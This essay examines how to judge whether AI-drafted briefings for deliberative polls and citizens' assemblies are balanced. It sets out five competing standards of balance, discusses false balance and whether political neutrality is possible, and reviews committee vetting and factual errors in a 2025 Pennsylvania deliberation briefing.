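# Testing whether AI-written policy briefings are balanced enough for public deliberation

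## Briefings in public deliberation and the use of language models to write them

In public deliberation, ordinary people come together to learn about a policy question, discuss it and then say what they think should happen. Governments and civic organisations use it to find out what people would want once they had looked into an issue. Before the discussion starts, the organisers usually give every participant a briefing, a document that sets out background facts and the arguments for and against each proposal. A proposal is a single policy statement that participants discuss and rate, such as "the city should introduce a congestion charge". Organisers can now have part of the briefing written by a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write or edit text on request. If they do, they need a way to check whether the briefing favours one side.

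### How a deliberative poll runs

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since run it over 150 times in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin writes that its purpose is to find out what the public would want done if people could consider the issue under good conditions, meaning accurate evidence for and against each option, time to discuss it in depth, and answers to their questions.

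The organisers first draw a random sample of the population, large enough to check that it resembles the whole in opinions as well as demographics. They survey the sample before its members see any material, then send them the briefing. The participants later gather for a weekend, or meet by video, and split into small groups, each with a moderator who keeps the discussion civil and stops anyone from dominating it. Each group draws up questions for a panel of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again on a confidential form, so nobody has to conform to the group. A control group, which answers the same questions without deliberating, helps the organisers separate the effect of the process from that of outside events.

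Some polls add a questionnaire on arrival. According to Fishkin and Luskin's *Deliberative polling*, the change from the first questionnaire to the last then estimates the effect of the whole process, including the reading and talking that people do at home beforehand, while the change from arrival to the end estimates the effect of the weekend. Neither figure isolates the effect of the briefing, because participants read it at home during weeks when they may also be following the news and arguing with their families, and then bring its arguments into the small groups.

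One large example is America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019. NORC's *America in One Room* describes a nationally representative sample of 523 registered voters, who filled in a questionnaire before seeing any project materials and then read printed arguments for and against each proposal. The briefing ran to 60 pages, according to *America in One Room* by Helena, a non-profit that helped stage the event, and covered five issues: the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, a conference presentation of the findings, reports a control group of 844. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a smaller poll from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI. The lab again compared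 participants with control groups.

Participants' opinions can change substantially. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. These before-and-after figures have no control group for comparison, so they cannot separate the effects of the discussion, the briefing and that year's news.

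### Assemblies and online consultations

A citizens' assembly also starts with a random, broadly representative selection of people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, estimate that it typically has between 50 and 200 members. They hear evidence and work towards joint recommendations, whereas a deliberative poll adds up private answers. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, say that over 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and related forums have been run so far. They regard the shared decision as part of what makes the exercise deliberation. Fishkin sees weaknesses in this approach, at least for small bodies modelled on juries. He argues that with about 25 members, nobody can test statistically whether the group was representative or whether its changes of opinion were more than noise, and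 that the search for a verdict puts pressure on dissenters.

Online consultations sacrifice most of the discussion to include more people. Anyone may contribute, and the French national consultation of 2019 drew 1.9 million submissions through its website, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. Enríquez and colleagues complain that people in open comment periods mostly state their views without engaging with the alternatives.

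The Program for Public Consultation (2024) runs surveys it calls policymaking simulations, in which each respondent gets a briefing and then evaluates arguments for and against a proposal. Respondents answer alone, with no other participants to object to a lopsided briefing and no experts to question, so a fault in the briefing matters more than it would in a deliberative poll.

### What a briefing looks like, and why people depend on it

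UH Hobby School's *Greater Houston Deliberates*, the policy booklet for a deliberative poll on immigration at the University of Houston, follows the usual layout. Each entry states the proposal in one sentence, followed by two columns, "Arguments For" and "Arguments Against", with numbered points of one to several sentences. A separate packet contains the background and a glossary. The entry on whether police should be able to ask crime victims about their immigration status has four arguments on each side, but the entry on public funding for immigration legal services has six for and five against, and the one on ending in-state tuition for undocumented students has three for and four against. The entry on court-appointed lawyers has two arguments on each side, but only one of the four, an argument in favour, has a footnote citing a source.

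Which political side's arguments appear in each column depends on the proposal. The tuition proposal would take a benefit away from undocumented students, while another, on student loan forgiveness, would extend one to them. A reader who favours tighter rules would therefore find their arguments in the left column for the first proposal and the right column for the second. The pro case means all the arguments a briefing gives for a proposal, and the con case means all those it gives against it, whichever party holds them.

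Participants rely on the briefing because most of them arrive with little other information. Political scientists use the term "rational ignorance" for the idea that busy people have little reason to study the details of competing policies, because one vote or opinion hardly changes the outcome. The Program for Public Consultation adds that on many issues Americans have not heard the key arguments on each side, and that their answers to ordinary polls then shift with small changes in the wording of the question. The briefing may be the first place where such readers see the arguments for and against a proposal together, and the small groups start their discussions from those arguments. An argument that the briefing omits can still come up, but only if a participant or an expert thinks to raise it.

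Chwalisz and colleagues note that information packs are often long and text-heavy, and that people with more time and education are more likely to read them. Organisers therefore have good reason to want a shorter, plainer text than the one their experts gave them.

### An example: the congestion charge

The running example is an invented case in which a city is considering a weekday charge on private cars that enter its centre. The city plans a deliberative poll on the proposal "the city should introduce a congestion charge". The briefing is two pages long. The first explains how the charge would work, who would be exempt and what traffic in the centre is like now. The second gives four arguments for the proposal and four against.

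| Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|
| Fewer cars would enter the centre, so buses and the remaining traffic would move faster. | A flat charge takes a larger share of a low earner's income than of a high earner's. |
| The air on the busiest streets would be cleaner. | Shops and restaurants in the centre could lose customers who come by car. |
| The income could pay for better public transport. | Drivers avoiding the charge could fill the streets just outside the zone. |
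| Drivers would pay for some of the delay they cause to others. | People who work at night or live far from a bus route may have no alternative to driving. |

The city's staff have a week to turn a folder of consultants' reports, newspaper articles and letters from residents into these two pages, and they use a language model to do it.

### What a language model does to the text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of human writing to estimate which word is likely to come next. It writes by adding one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The software usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce different wording on every run, and an early difference affects everything that follows. One even-handed draft therefore does not guarantee that the next will be even-handed. Sharoff (2026) adds in *The Almost Intelligent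 Revolution* that models tend to amplify patterns that are frequent in their training text. In a briefing, this could favour the familiar argument over the locally important one.

In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray suggests uses of AI that include writing briefing materials. The OECD lists nine kinds of AI use in citizen participation, including drafting and adapting information on policy issues. Preparing a briefing involves several tasks, and each can bias the text in a different way.

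**Drafting arguments.** The wording of a request can affect the political slant of the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared requests that asked the same question in the vocabulary of one political side or the other, and the models' answers moved towards the side whose words the request used. They moved further when the request included a politically loaded premise. Two officials may therefore get different briefings on the same policy if one asks about "the new driver tax" and the other about "the clean air charge".

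**Summarising sources.** A summary can keep a conclusion and lose the reasoning that supported it. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) cites human evaluations in which model-written summaries of argumentative texts were weak where the task required logical understanding. Summaries can also change a source's tone. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise news articles and found a pervasive drift towards centrist framing, as scored by a single automated evaluator. In a briefing, this drift would make a source's forceful case for one side milder than the original.

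Shortening a briefing can bias it by cutting evidence from one side but only padding from the other. It can also remove points that matter to only a few people. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon viewpoints, and gives the hypothetical example of 200 comments about one immigrant neighbourhood among 10,000 on a transit plan. A shortened version of the congestion briefing could easily leave out the streets just outside the zone.

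Simplifying a text can change what a claim means or how strong it sounds. Sharoff gives an example from iDem, a European project that adapts official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The original sentence gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. The model wrote that baby boys were expected to live 77 years and baby girls 81. This version is an improvement, but it reduces the gap between the sexes from 4.2 years to 4, which would matter if one side's argument rested on the gap. The project found that between 92% and 96% of the sentences it assessed in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying, so few passages would be left unedited.

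Software can also tailor the explanation to each reader's background. Weinberg warns that this could leave people in the same discussion working from different sets of facts.

Machine translation may convey one side's arguments less well than another's. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested models on speeches from the European Parliament and found that they translated the traditional parties of left and right better than the radical left and the far right. The models also translated the Greens poorly, so distance from the political centre cannot fully explain the differences.

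### How far organisers use AI in 2026

AI is used in public deliberation more to process what participants say than to prepare what they read. The American cases that Weinberg described for the think tank Carnegie in May 2026 are examples. The state programme Engaged California first used such tools for a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used them to analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. Weinberg finds no established international standard or certification for AI tools in deliberation, whereas voting technology has international monitoring norms.

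Chwalisz and colleagues reported in July 2026 that practitioners are experimenting with AI for transcription, translation, summaries and learning materials. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each member received an AI-generated summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. Chwalisz and colleagues welcome the use of AI to turn a finished information pack into a podcast or video. They treat assembling the evidence as a different task, and want human subject experts involved in both assembling it and writing the first drafts.

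Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how often AI is used in public deliberation, including to write briefings. The OECD built its list on 50 cases from 22 countries, found through desk research, and cautions that they do not represent AI use in general. People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1* found automatic translation in 19 of 30 digital participation platforms, but that does not show how many briefings were translated. When DemocracyNext invited practitioners to a survey on AI in assemblies and juries, the Global Democracy Coalition's *Call for Applications* promised the field its "first grounded overview". A language model appears to have been used for at least one briefing, prepared for a deliberation in Pennsylvania, in which Votebeat (2025) reported errors and apparently AI-generated passages.

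The staff in the invented city would have little beyond their own reading to help them judge whether the model's briefing is fair to both sides. The briefing is two pages long, with four arguments in each column and columns of about the same length.

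## What a balanced briefing could mean

A briefing with four arguments in each column is balanced in one sense, probably the first that the staff in the invented city would check. A shop owner who opposes the congestion charge may care more about whether the briefing makes the point about lost customers well, and a traffic engineer may care more about whether the point is true. People use "balanced" to mean at least five different things, and a briefing can be balanced in one sense but not the others.

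| Standard | A briefing meets it if |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | the pro case and the con case have the same number of arguments, the same space, equally prominent positions and the same tone |
| Best case | each side's case is as strong as an honest, well-informed supporter of that side could make it |
| Equal effect | the pro case moves readers towards the proposal as far as the con case moves them away from it |
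| Equal approval | the same percentage of supporters and of opponents say that the briefing presents their side fairly |
| Proportionate weight | each claim gets space and confident wording in proportion to the evidence for it |

### What each standard requires

Equal treatment is the only one of the five that an organiser can check from the text alone. It resembles a rule that many journalists follow. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) takes its definition of that rule from the media scholar Robert Entman, who wrote that reporters should give both sides of a dispute "roughly equal attention".

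Number, space, order and tone can favour different sides. In the congestion briefing, the four arguments against the charge get more space, with 60 words to the 44 for the four in favour. But the supporters' case is worded more confidently, since three of their arguments state what "would" happen, while three of the opponents' state only what "could" or "may" happen. Both are matters of emphasis, the weight that a text gives an argument through space, order and confidence of wording, and there is no obvious way to weigh 16 extra words against a few cautious verbs. Boykoff and Boykoff add that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time favours the side with familiar ideas. Most readers will see at once how a shop could lose customers. The argument that drivers should pay for the delay they cause depends on a less familiar idea, that each extra car slows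 all the others but its driver does not bear that delay, and one line is hardly enough to explain it.

The best-case standard comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question have no grounds for preferring it. He thought they need to hear the opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form", from people who believe them and defend them in earnest. He did not think it was enough for students to hear those arguments from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. A city that wants a congestion charge and writes the case against it is in much the same position as those teachers. A language model is not an earnest opponent either, although it has learned from the writing of many. Mill wanted people to hear strong opposing arguments because they help people understand a question,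 and his reasoning does not require the two cases to be equally strong.

Equal effect is measured by how much each case changes readers' opinions. An organiser could give one random group only the pro case, another only the con case, and a third neither. If the pro case raised average support by six points and the con case lowered it by six, the effects would be equal. The result depends on the readers as well as the text, so the same briefing could pass in one city and fail in another. An excellent argument may change nobody's mind if everyone has already heard it, and in a city where nearly everyone favours the charge, support has little room to rise.

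Equal approval lets people with a stake in the issue judge whether a briefing is balanced. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes maximum equal approval, which also requires the shared level of approval to be as high as possible. The approval gap is the difference between supporters' and opponents' approval. When the gap is zero, both sides approve of the briefing equally, but it may still leave out an argument that none of them has heard.

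The standard of proportionate weight applies to each claim separately. If most of the well-supported claims favour one side, that side's case should be longer and stated more confidently. Someone has to judge the evidence before anyone can apply the standard.

### How the standards conflict

The congestion briefing claims that buses and the remaining cars would move faster in the centre, and that drivers avoiding the charge could fill the streets just outside the zone. Suppose the staff's folder holds traffic counts from several cities that support the first claim, but only one resident's letter that supports the second. (The city and this evidence are both invented.) The draft gives each claim one line, so it meets the standard of equal treatment but not the standard of proportionate weight.

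The staff could add "traffic counts from several cities support this" to one line and "there is little evidence for this" to the other. The weight would then match the evidence, but the tone would differ between the columns, and opponents who live just outside the zone might well call the briefing slanted. If enough of them did, the briefing would fail on equal approval too. Deleting the weak claim instead would leave four arguments on one side and three on the other.

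An able opponent of the charge might delete the claim about the surrounding streets anyway, because only a letter supports it, and use the room to explain what the charge would cost a night-shift cleaner with no bus home. The con case might then be stronger with fewer arguments, so the best-case standard can also conflict with giving each side the same number of arguments.

Suppose the staff have made both cases as good as they honestly can, and a trial finds that the pro case raises support by eight points while the con case lowers it by three. The staff could make the effects equal by cutting a good argument for the charge or by exaggerating the danger to shops. Either change would make the briefing worse by the best-case standard, and the exaggeration would also state a claim more confidently than the evidence allows. Equal effects can also hide faults, because a strong case written badly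 might move readers as much as a weak case written well.

Supporters and opponents may also both call a briefing fair because they find their own arguments in it, even though one column moves undecided readers much further than the other. Committed people are poorly placed to notice this, since neither column is likely to change their minds.

### Should the two cases be equally strong?

Strength asymmetry is the difference in strength between the pro case and the con case, measured by readers' judgments or by effects on opinion. The argument against aiming for a difference of zero is that some proposals are better than others. If a city proposed to charge only red cars, an honest case against the proposal would be far stronger than an honest case for it. To make the two cases equally strong, staff would have to hold back good objections or invent merits.

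Stray argues that training a chatbot to have no effect on how people intend to vote would penalise every change of mind, including those that came from learning something true. The chatbot might then hide important information or even lie. Stray concludes that a shift in opinion is not by itself evidence of bias, because better arguments could have caused it, rather than something the chatbot left out. Likewise, deliberately weakening one side's arguments in a briefing would spoil the good conditions that a deliberative poll is supposed to provide.

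But someone has to decide that the merits are unequal. That is easy with red cars, but the merits of the congestion charge are what the participants have come to discuss. If the staff think the supporters have the better case and write the briefing accordingly, any rise in support will partly reflect the staff's opinion. A city that hopes to spend the income from the charge also has an interest in the outcome. A rule of equal strength is crude, but it gives opponents some protection without requiring them to trust the organiser.

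This is a good reason for organisers not to grade the proposal as a whole, but a less convincing reason not to grade individual claims, because they cannot avoid doing that. Staff who reduce a folder of reports and letters to four arguments a side have already judged which ones deserve a place. Aiming for equal strength also assumes that neither side has a much better case. A large difference in strength is therefore a reason to look for a cause. The staff may have missed an argument or worded one weakly, in which case they should fix it, or one side may simply have a weaker case.

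### Facts and values

Organisers can grade factual claims with more confidence than value claims. Whether buses would move faster is a factual question, and evidence can in principle settle it. Whether cleaner air is worth the trouble to people who work at night is a value question. Evidence can show how much cleaner the air would be and how many people would be affected, but two people who agree on all that can still disagree about the charge. Mill made a similar distinction. He wrote that in geometry all the argument is on one side, whereas in morals, politics and social relations people have to weigh conflicting reasons. He put natural science in between, because scientists always have to rule out another possible explanation of the same facts.

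Many arguments in a briefing combine a factual claim with a value judgment. For example, a flat charge for driving into the centre takes a larger share of a low earner's income than of a high earner's, if both drive in equally often. This fact counts against the proposal only if the difference is unfair, an assumption the briefing leaves the reader to supply. The staff can check how many low earners drive into the centre and leave the question of fairness to the participants.

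Some factual questions can't be settled before the charge begins, such as how it will affect restaurants in this city. Giving weight in proportion to the evidence then means stating how uncertain the forecast is, without endorsing one prediction. The choice of facts can also favour a side. A background page with three paragraphs on air quality and nothing on household budgets could be accurate in every sentence and still help the charge's supporters.

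OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates facts from values in a similar way. Models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and generally give context without taking a stance on moral ones. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which they should call wrong. On topics with several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. This combines the best-case standard with proportionate weight, but the two measures of proportion can conflict, for example when a popular claim has little evidence behind it.

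### False balance

False balance means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of media biases, attributes it to an honourable wish to avoid bias by showing both sides and letting the audience decide. Gerken, a philosopher who works on science reporting, describes a tension between the journalistic ideals of presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony.

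In the best-known study of the problem, Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that dealt with its causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach they considered closest to the scientific consensus. Of 367 stories about what to do, 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action.

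A blog post, Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), accepts the finding about causes but objects to the one about action. Science can establish that humans are warming the climate, but what governments should do about it is a different kind of question. The post points out that Maxwell Boykoff himself, in a later article, called the human contribution a matter of clear consensus and the seriousness of the threat a judgement call that deserves debate. By the 2004 paper's standard, a briefing that set out voluntary and mandatory climate policies with equal care would be biased, yet a public deliberation on climate policy needs such a briefing. Its factual claims, such as how far a voluntary scheme had cut emissions, would still have to match the evidence.

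The BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) makes the same distinction. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote its independent assessment, parodied false balance with a mathematician who discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, a campaigner who insists that it is 5, and a presenter who concludes that it is something like 4.5. He also discussed the scare over whether the MMR vaccine caused autism. A survey during the scare found that most people thought there must be equal evidence on both sides because the media had given both sides equal time, although experts had by then thoroughly discredited the claim. A survey cannot show how much of the mistaken belief came from the equal time, but readers of a briefing could draw the same conclusion from two columns of equal length.

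Jones did not extend the criticism to policy. He thought the argument over how to respond to warming was far from resolved, and that even a group known for casting doubt on man-made climate change should have a voice in it. The Trust concluded that programme makers must make clear to the audience what is well-established fact and what is opinion, without shutting out critics. Ponsford (2014), in *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*, reported Jones's complaint that BBC News was still making the same mistakes.

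A briefing may sometimes need to include a poorly supported claim, because participants have heard it and will raise it in their small groups. Including it also fits Mill's view that people do not understand why a theory is true until they know why its rivals fail. The briefing can state the claim and then describe the evidence against it, but the claim may still persuade some participants. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research by Barrera and colleagues (2020) in which false claims swayed audiences even when a fact-check accompanied them.

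Language models may now be less prone to false balance than those newspapers were. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three models answered science questions when users voiced scepticism about the science. An automated grader found almost no false balance, and one model, Llama, responded to the sceptics with roughly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. But filling in a briefing template is a different task, because an official who asks for four arguments on each side has told the model to fill both columns, whatever the evidence.

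### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral, meaning that it favours no political viewpoint over another. Part of their argument is philosophical. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, so a briefing that recommended setting a congestion charge at half the proposed rate would still not be neutral. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because a text's consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.

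The people who write a model's training text and rate its answers have opinions, and their biases can pass into the model. A model's wording also varies from run to run, so even a model that is neutral on average could produce a biased draft. This matters to a city that will print only one draft.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers can approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing a request or labelling the answer's bias. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating all users alike, or to the whole market, where users could compare systems with different biases. The closest to a briefing is "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting all reasonable viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues note its drawbacks: people disagree about which viewpoints are reasonable,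 a long list can overwhelm the reader, and presenting viewpoints equally can make weak ones look as credible as strong ones.

Fisher and colleagues also tried their categories on four models, all since superseded. GPT-4o gave a pluralist answer to 99.3% of prompts asking for a political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8% of cases. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave pluralist answers to 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers counted this as a departure from the desired behaviour because they wanted direct answers to those questions, so their measure of neutrality depends on their own view of which questions are open.

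The philosophical argument against neutrality is less of a problem for a briefing than for a chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values those forms depend on. An organiser of a deliberative poll has already accepted that people should hear one another out, and needs to be fair only to the two sides of one proposal. The five standards would still conflict, even with a better model.

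### Choosing a standard before a test

Each kind of test gives evidence about a particular standard. Counting arguments and words tests for equal treatment. An organiser can find out whether a side's case is at its best by asking its committed supporters what they would add or change. A randomised experiment can compare effects on opinion, a survey of supporters and opponents can measure the approval gap, and a check of each claim against its sources can show whether the weight matches the evidence. A good result on one test gives little evidence about the other standards, so an organiser who reports only that a briefing "passed a balance test" has left out the most important detail, which is the standard it was tested against.

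A written standard can make judgements more consistent. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that neutrality has no single numerical definition, and worked with experts on a flowchart that applies different rules to different requests. An answer to a question about what should happen must present the sides evenly without steering the reader. An answer fails if it treats a strongly supported claim and a weakly supported one as equivalent. If a user asks for the case for one side, a neutral answer makes that case rather than refusing.

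Two experts then independently applied the flowchart to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed somewhat less, at 0.65, on which way the failing answers leaned. People can evidently apply such rules reasonably consistently, but that doesn't mean opponents of a proposal would accept the rules. Goldfarb and colleagues say their definitions are not the only ones or necessarily the best.

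The city could decide, for example, that the briefing should present each side's best case and weigh factual claims by the evidence, and that the number of arguments for each side may differ as a result. It would also need to decide which standard takes priority when two conflict, as they do over the streets outside the zone. It should publish these decisions before the model writes anything, because staff who wait for the test results can pick whichever standard the draft meets.

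## How deliberative polls check their briefings, and an AI-edited briefing that went wrong

Organisers of deliberative polls were checking briefings for balance long before language models could write them. They ask a committee of people who disagree about the issue to approve a draft before any participant reads it. Fishkin includes this step in his criteria for a good public consultation. He says the committee should check that the briefing gives the strongest available arguments for and against each proposal, which is the best-case standard, and that those arguments rest on evidence, which is an added condition. The members read the text and use their judgement to decide whether it meets the standard.

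### Who writes the briefing and who approves it

Elliott (2005), in *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, a manual for practitioners, describes the procedure in detail. The project team recruits a steering group, which keeps decision makers, sponsors and the polling firm informed, and a separate advisory group, which deals with the content. The advisers should be credible experts on the issue, "neutral if they exist", and should together represent a balance of perspectives. The organisers consult stakeholders on various sides to work out the options, then describe each one with its pros and cons in ordinary language. The advisory group checks that the briefing is balanced and accurate, which can take several drafts.

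The advisers then publicly vouch for the briefing by letting the organisers print their names in it. Experts whose names will appear in the briefing have a reason to read it properly, and participants who distrust the organisers can look up who approved it. Elliott also recommends testing the text on members of the public to see whether supporters of each option find the options equally credible.

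The committee's role varies. Fishkin (2018) describes a committee that sets the agenda and creates the briefing itself. Between 1996 and 1998, eight deliberative polls in Texas asked electricity customers how the state should get its power. *Strategies of Public Consultation* (Fishkin, 2006) reports that advisory groups of all the relevant stakeholders supervised the briefing, the questionnaire, the agenda and the choice of experts. Fishkin told Salon (2025) that the state regulator had approved these projects with each of eight utility companies. The companies had a financial interest in the answers, so a briefing they alone controlled would have convinced few people.

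The advisory group for What's Next California, a 2011 poll on reforming the state's government, compiled 30 proposals, according to *Deliberative Agenda Setting* (Fishkin, Kousser and colleagues, 2015). Each proposal had its own page in the briefing, with a short summary and a table of pros and cons. The whole document was more than 100 pages long.

Experts and committed stakeholders notice different faults. An election lawyer would see that a briefing misstates the law, while a campaigner against a proposal would see that the best objection is missing. Elliott asks mainly for experts, whereas the Texas groups consisted of stakeholders. A committee probably needs both, and for a briefing on local policy it also needs people who know the area.

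### The objection that someone has to choose the committee

If a briefing's balance depends on a balanced committee, someone has to make sure the committee is balanced. This is usually the organiser, whose own fairness the committee was meant to guarantee. An organiser who wanted a particular result could fill the opponents' seats with people who only mildly oppose the proposal, or who don't know the strongest objections to it, and then truthfully report that both sides had approved the text. People who really disagree about a policy may also disagree about how to describe it, so an honest committee might never approve anything.

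Fishkin has a good reply to the second worry. In Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy*, he describes large committees whose members hold sharply contrasting views, and explains that "we're not asking them to agree with the briefing document". They only have to agree that it is balanced and accurate. An opponent of the congestion charge could accept that the left-hand column states the supporters' case fairly and still think every argument in it fails.

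This reply does not settle who should choose the members. That is less of a problem where the interested parties are few, organised and well known, as they probably were in Texas, because any party left out would complain. Fishkin writes that in some of the polls advocates of coal had to share the stage with advocates of other forms of energy, and he uses coal as an example of "strategically incomplete" information. Campaigns for "clean coal" compare it with dirty coal. The comparison is accurate, but the tax incentives that the campaigns want would lead clean coal to replace natural gas and renewables, which are far cleaner. A rival from the gas industry would object to the claim even though a fact-checker would pass it.

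Most proposals have no such obvious rivals. In the invented city, there may be nobody to speak for night-shift workers or people just outside the zone, and an organiser who has never heard from them will not think to invite them. Other kinds of consultation give opposing advocates a more formal role in writing or checking the text. This reduces the organiser's influence, but someone still has to choose the advocates.

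### What participants' ratings measure

At the end of the final questionnaire, organisers also ask participants how valuable they found each part of the event. They sometimes treat the answers as evidence that the briefing was fair. After a national deliberative poll on climate and energy in 2021, Stanford University published replies to questions from a webinar audience. Several people had asked how the organisers could be sure they had not biased the participants. One reply was that experts with diverse views had vetted the material and that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants". In those evaluations, 83% of participants said the briefing had been valuable in helping them clarify their positions.

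A person can find a one-sided text very helpful for clarifying a position, so this question does not measure balance. According to another of the replies, the organisers also asked participants whether each part of the event was balanced, which comes closer to measuring it. But participants would be comparing the briefing with what they already knew, which was often very little.

The differences between parties are more useful than the totals. Among Democrats, 88% found the briefing valuable, compared with 80% of Republicans and 75% of independents. The gap was wider for the sessions with experts, which 87% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans found valuable. These figures could mean that the experts leaned towards the Democrats' view of climate policy, or that Republicans cared less about the subject to begin with.

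The organisers also reported that all 104 small groups moved in generally the same direction. This makes it unlikely that a few persuasive people produced the overall change, but every group had read the same briefing, and a slant in it could have moved them all. A control group can't rule this out either, because comparing participants with it measures the effect of the whole event, including any slant in the briefing.

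### The Pennsylvania poll of June 2025

In June 2025, Helena and the Stanford lab held America in One Room in a single state for the first time, at a hotel in Philadelphia. According to the organisers' executive summary, 175 registered voters from across Pennsylvania took part, with another 502 in the control group. *After deliberation, Pennsylvanians want better rural healthcare, federal judicial reform* (Wilkie, 2025), a report for the public broadcaster WITF, says that the participants considered about 60 proposals in three days, on elections, education, immigration, housing, health care and energy.

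Henry Elkus, who runs Helena, told Wilkie that the organisers had put the event together in two months, after a foundation he would not name gave a sum "in the low seven figures". He said neither Helena nor the foundation had any editorial control.

The briefing was 60 pages long, including background, or about one page per proposal. What's Next California had half as many proposals and more than three pages for each. Stephen Medvic, a political scientist who has run similar forums in Pennsylvania, told Wilkie that covering so many topics in so little time may have weakened the effect of the discussions. The number of topics would also have made the advisory committee's job harder, because no committee of ordinary size could include a strong supporter and a strong opponent of each of 60 proposals, or an expert on the law behind every one.

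Many of the election proposals came from a bill sponsored by Joanna McClinton, the Democratic Speaker of the state House. Votebeat's *Support for early voting, voter ID grows among Pennsylvanians* (2025) reports that the researchers worked with her office on the discussion prompts, and that she answered participants' questions on the third day. Joe Picozzi, a Republican state senator, answered questions on another panel. McClinton hoped to use the results in negotiations with the state Senate, so the briefing's accuracy had practical consequences.

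### What participants read

Reporters from Votebeat and Spotlight PA watched one of the small groups and checked the election sections of the briefing. WITF checked other parts. The table combines the main faults reported by Wilkie and in Votebeat's *How would ordinary voters resolve Pennsylvania's big election policy debates?* (2025).

| In the briefing | What the reporters found |
|---|---|
| Election officials may already start processing mail ballots ahead of time, within limits. | State law allows no processing before Election Day. |
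| An argument against earlier processing is that it "could increase wait times before results". | Election officials say that it would speed up the results. |
| The section on post-election audits does not mention any existing audits. | The state already requires two. |
| The Pennsylvania Promise, a plan to make college more affordable, began last year. | It never passed the legislature. |
| Pennsylvania has an Office of New Americans. | The legislature has not passed the proposal to create one. |

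Some of the citations also had broken links. That could be a sign of invented sources, but links break for ordinary reasons too, especially when writers reuse old material.

Both errors about mail ballots weakened the case for the same proposal, which would have let counties begin processing the ballots before Election Day. The practical argument for the proposal is that the public would learn the results sooner, but participants read in the arguments against it that they might have to wait longer. They also read that officials could already start early, which made the change look less necessary. Checking that the columns had equal numbers of arguments would have missed both errors, because it doesn't test whether the arguments are true.

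Some evidence suggests that participants' opinions depend on claims of this kind. In the California poll, support for longer terms for state legislators rose from 33% at first contact to 80% at the end of the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues found that participants were more likely to support the change if they thought legislators would spend less time campaigning, and less likely if they thought legislators would become less responsive to their districts. These are correlations, and people may accept an argument because they already like its conclusion. Still, if opinions depend even partly on what people expect a policy to do, a briefing that reverses the expected effect could change the poll's result.

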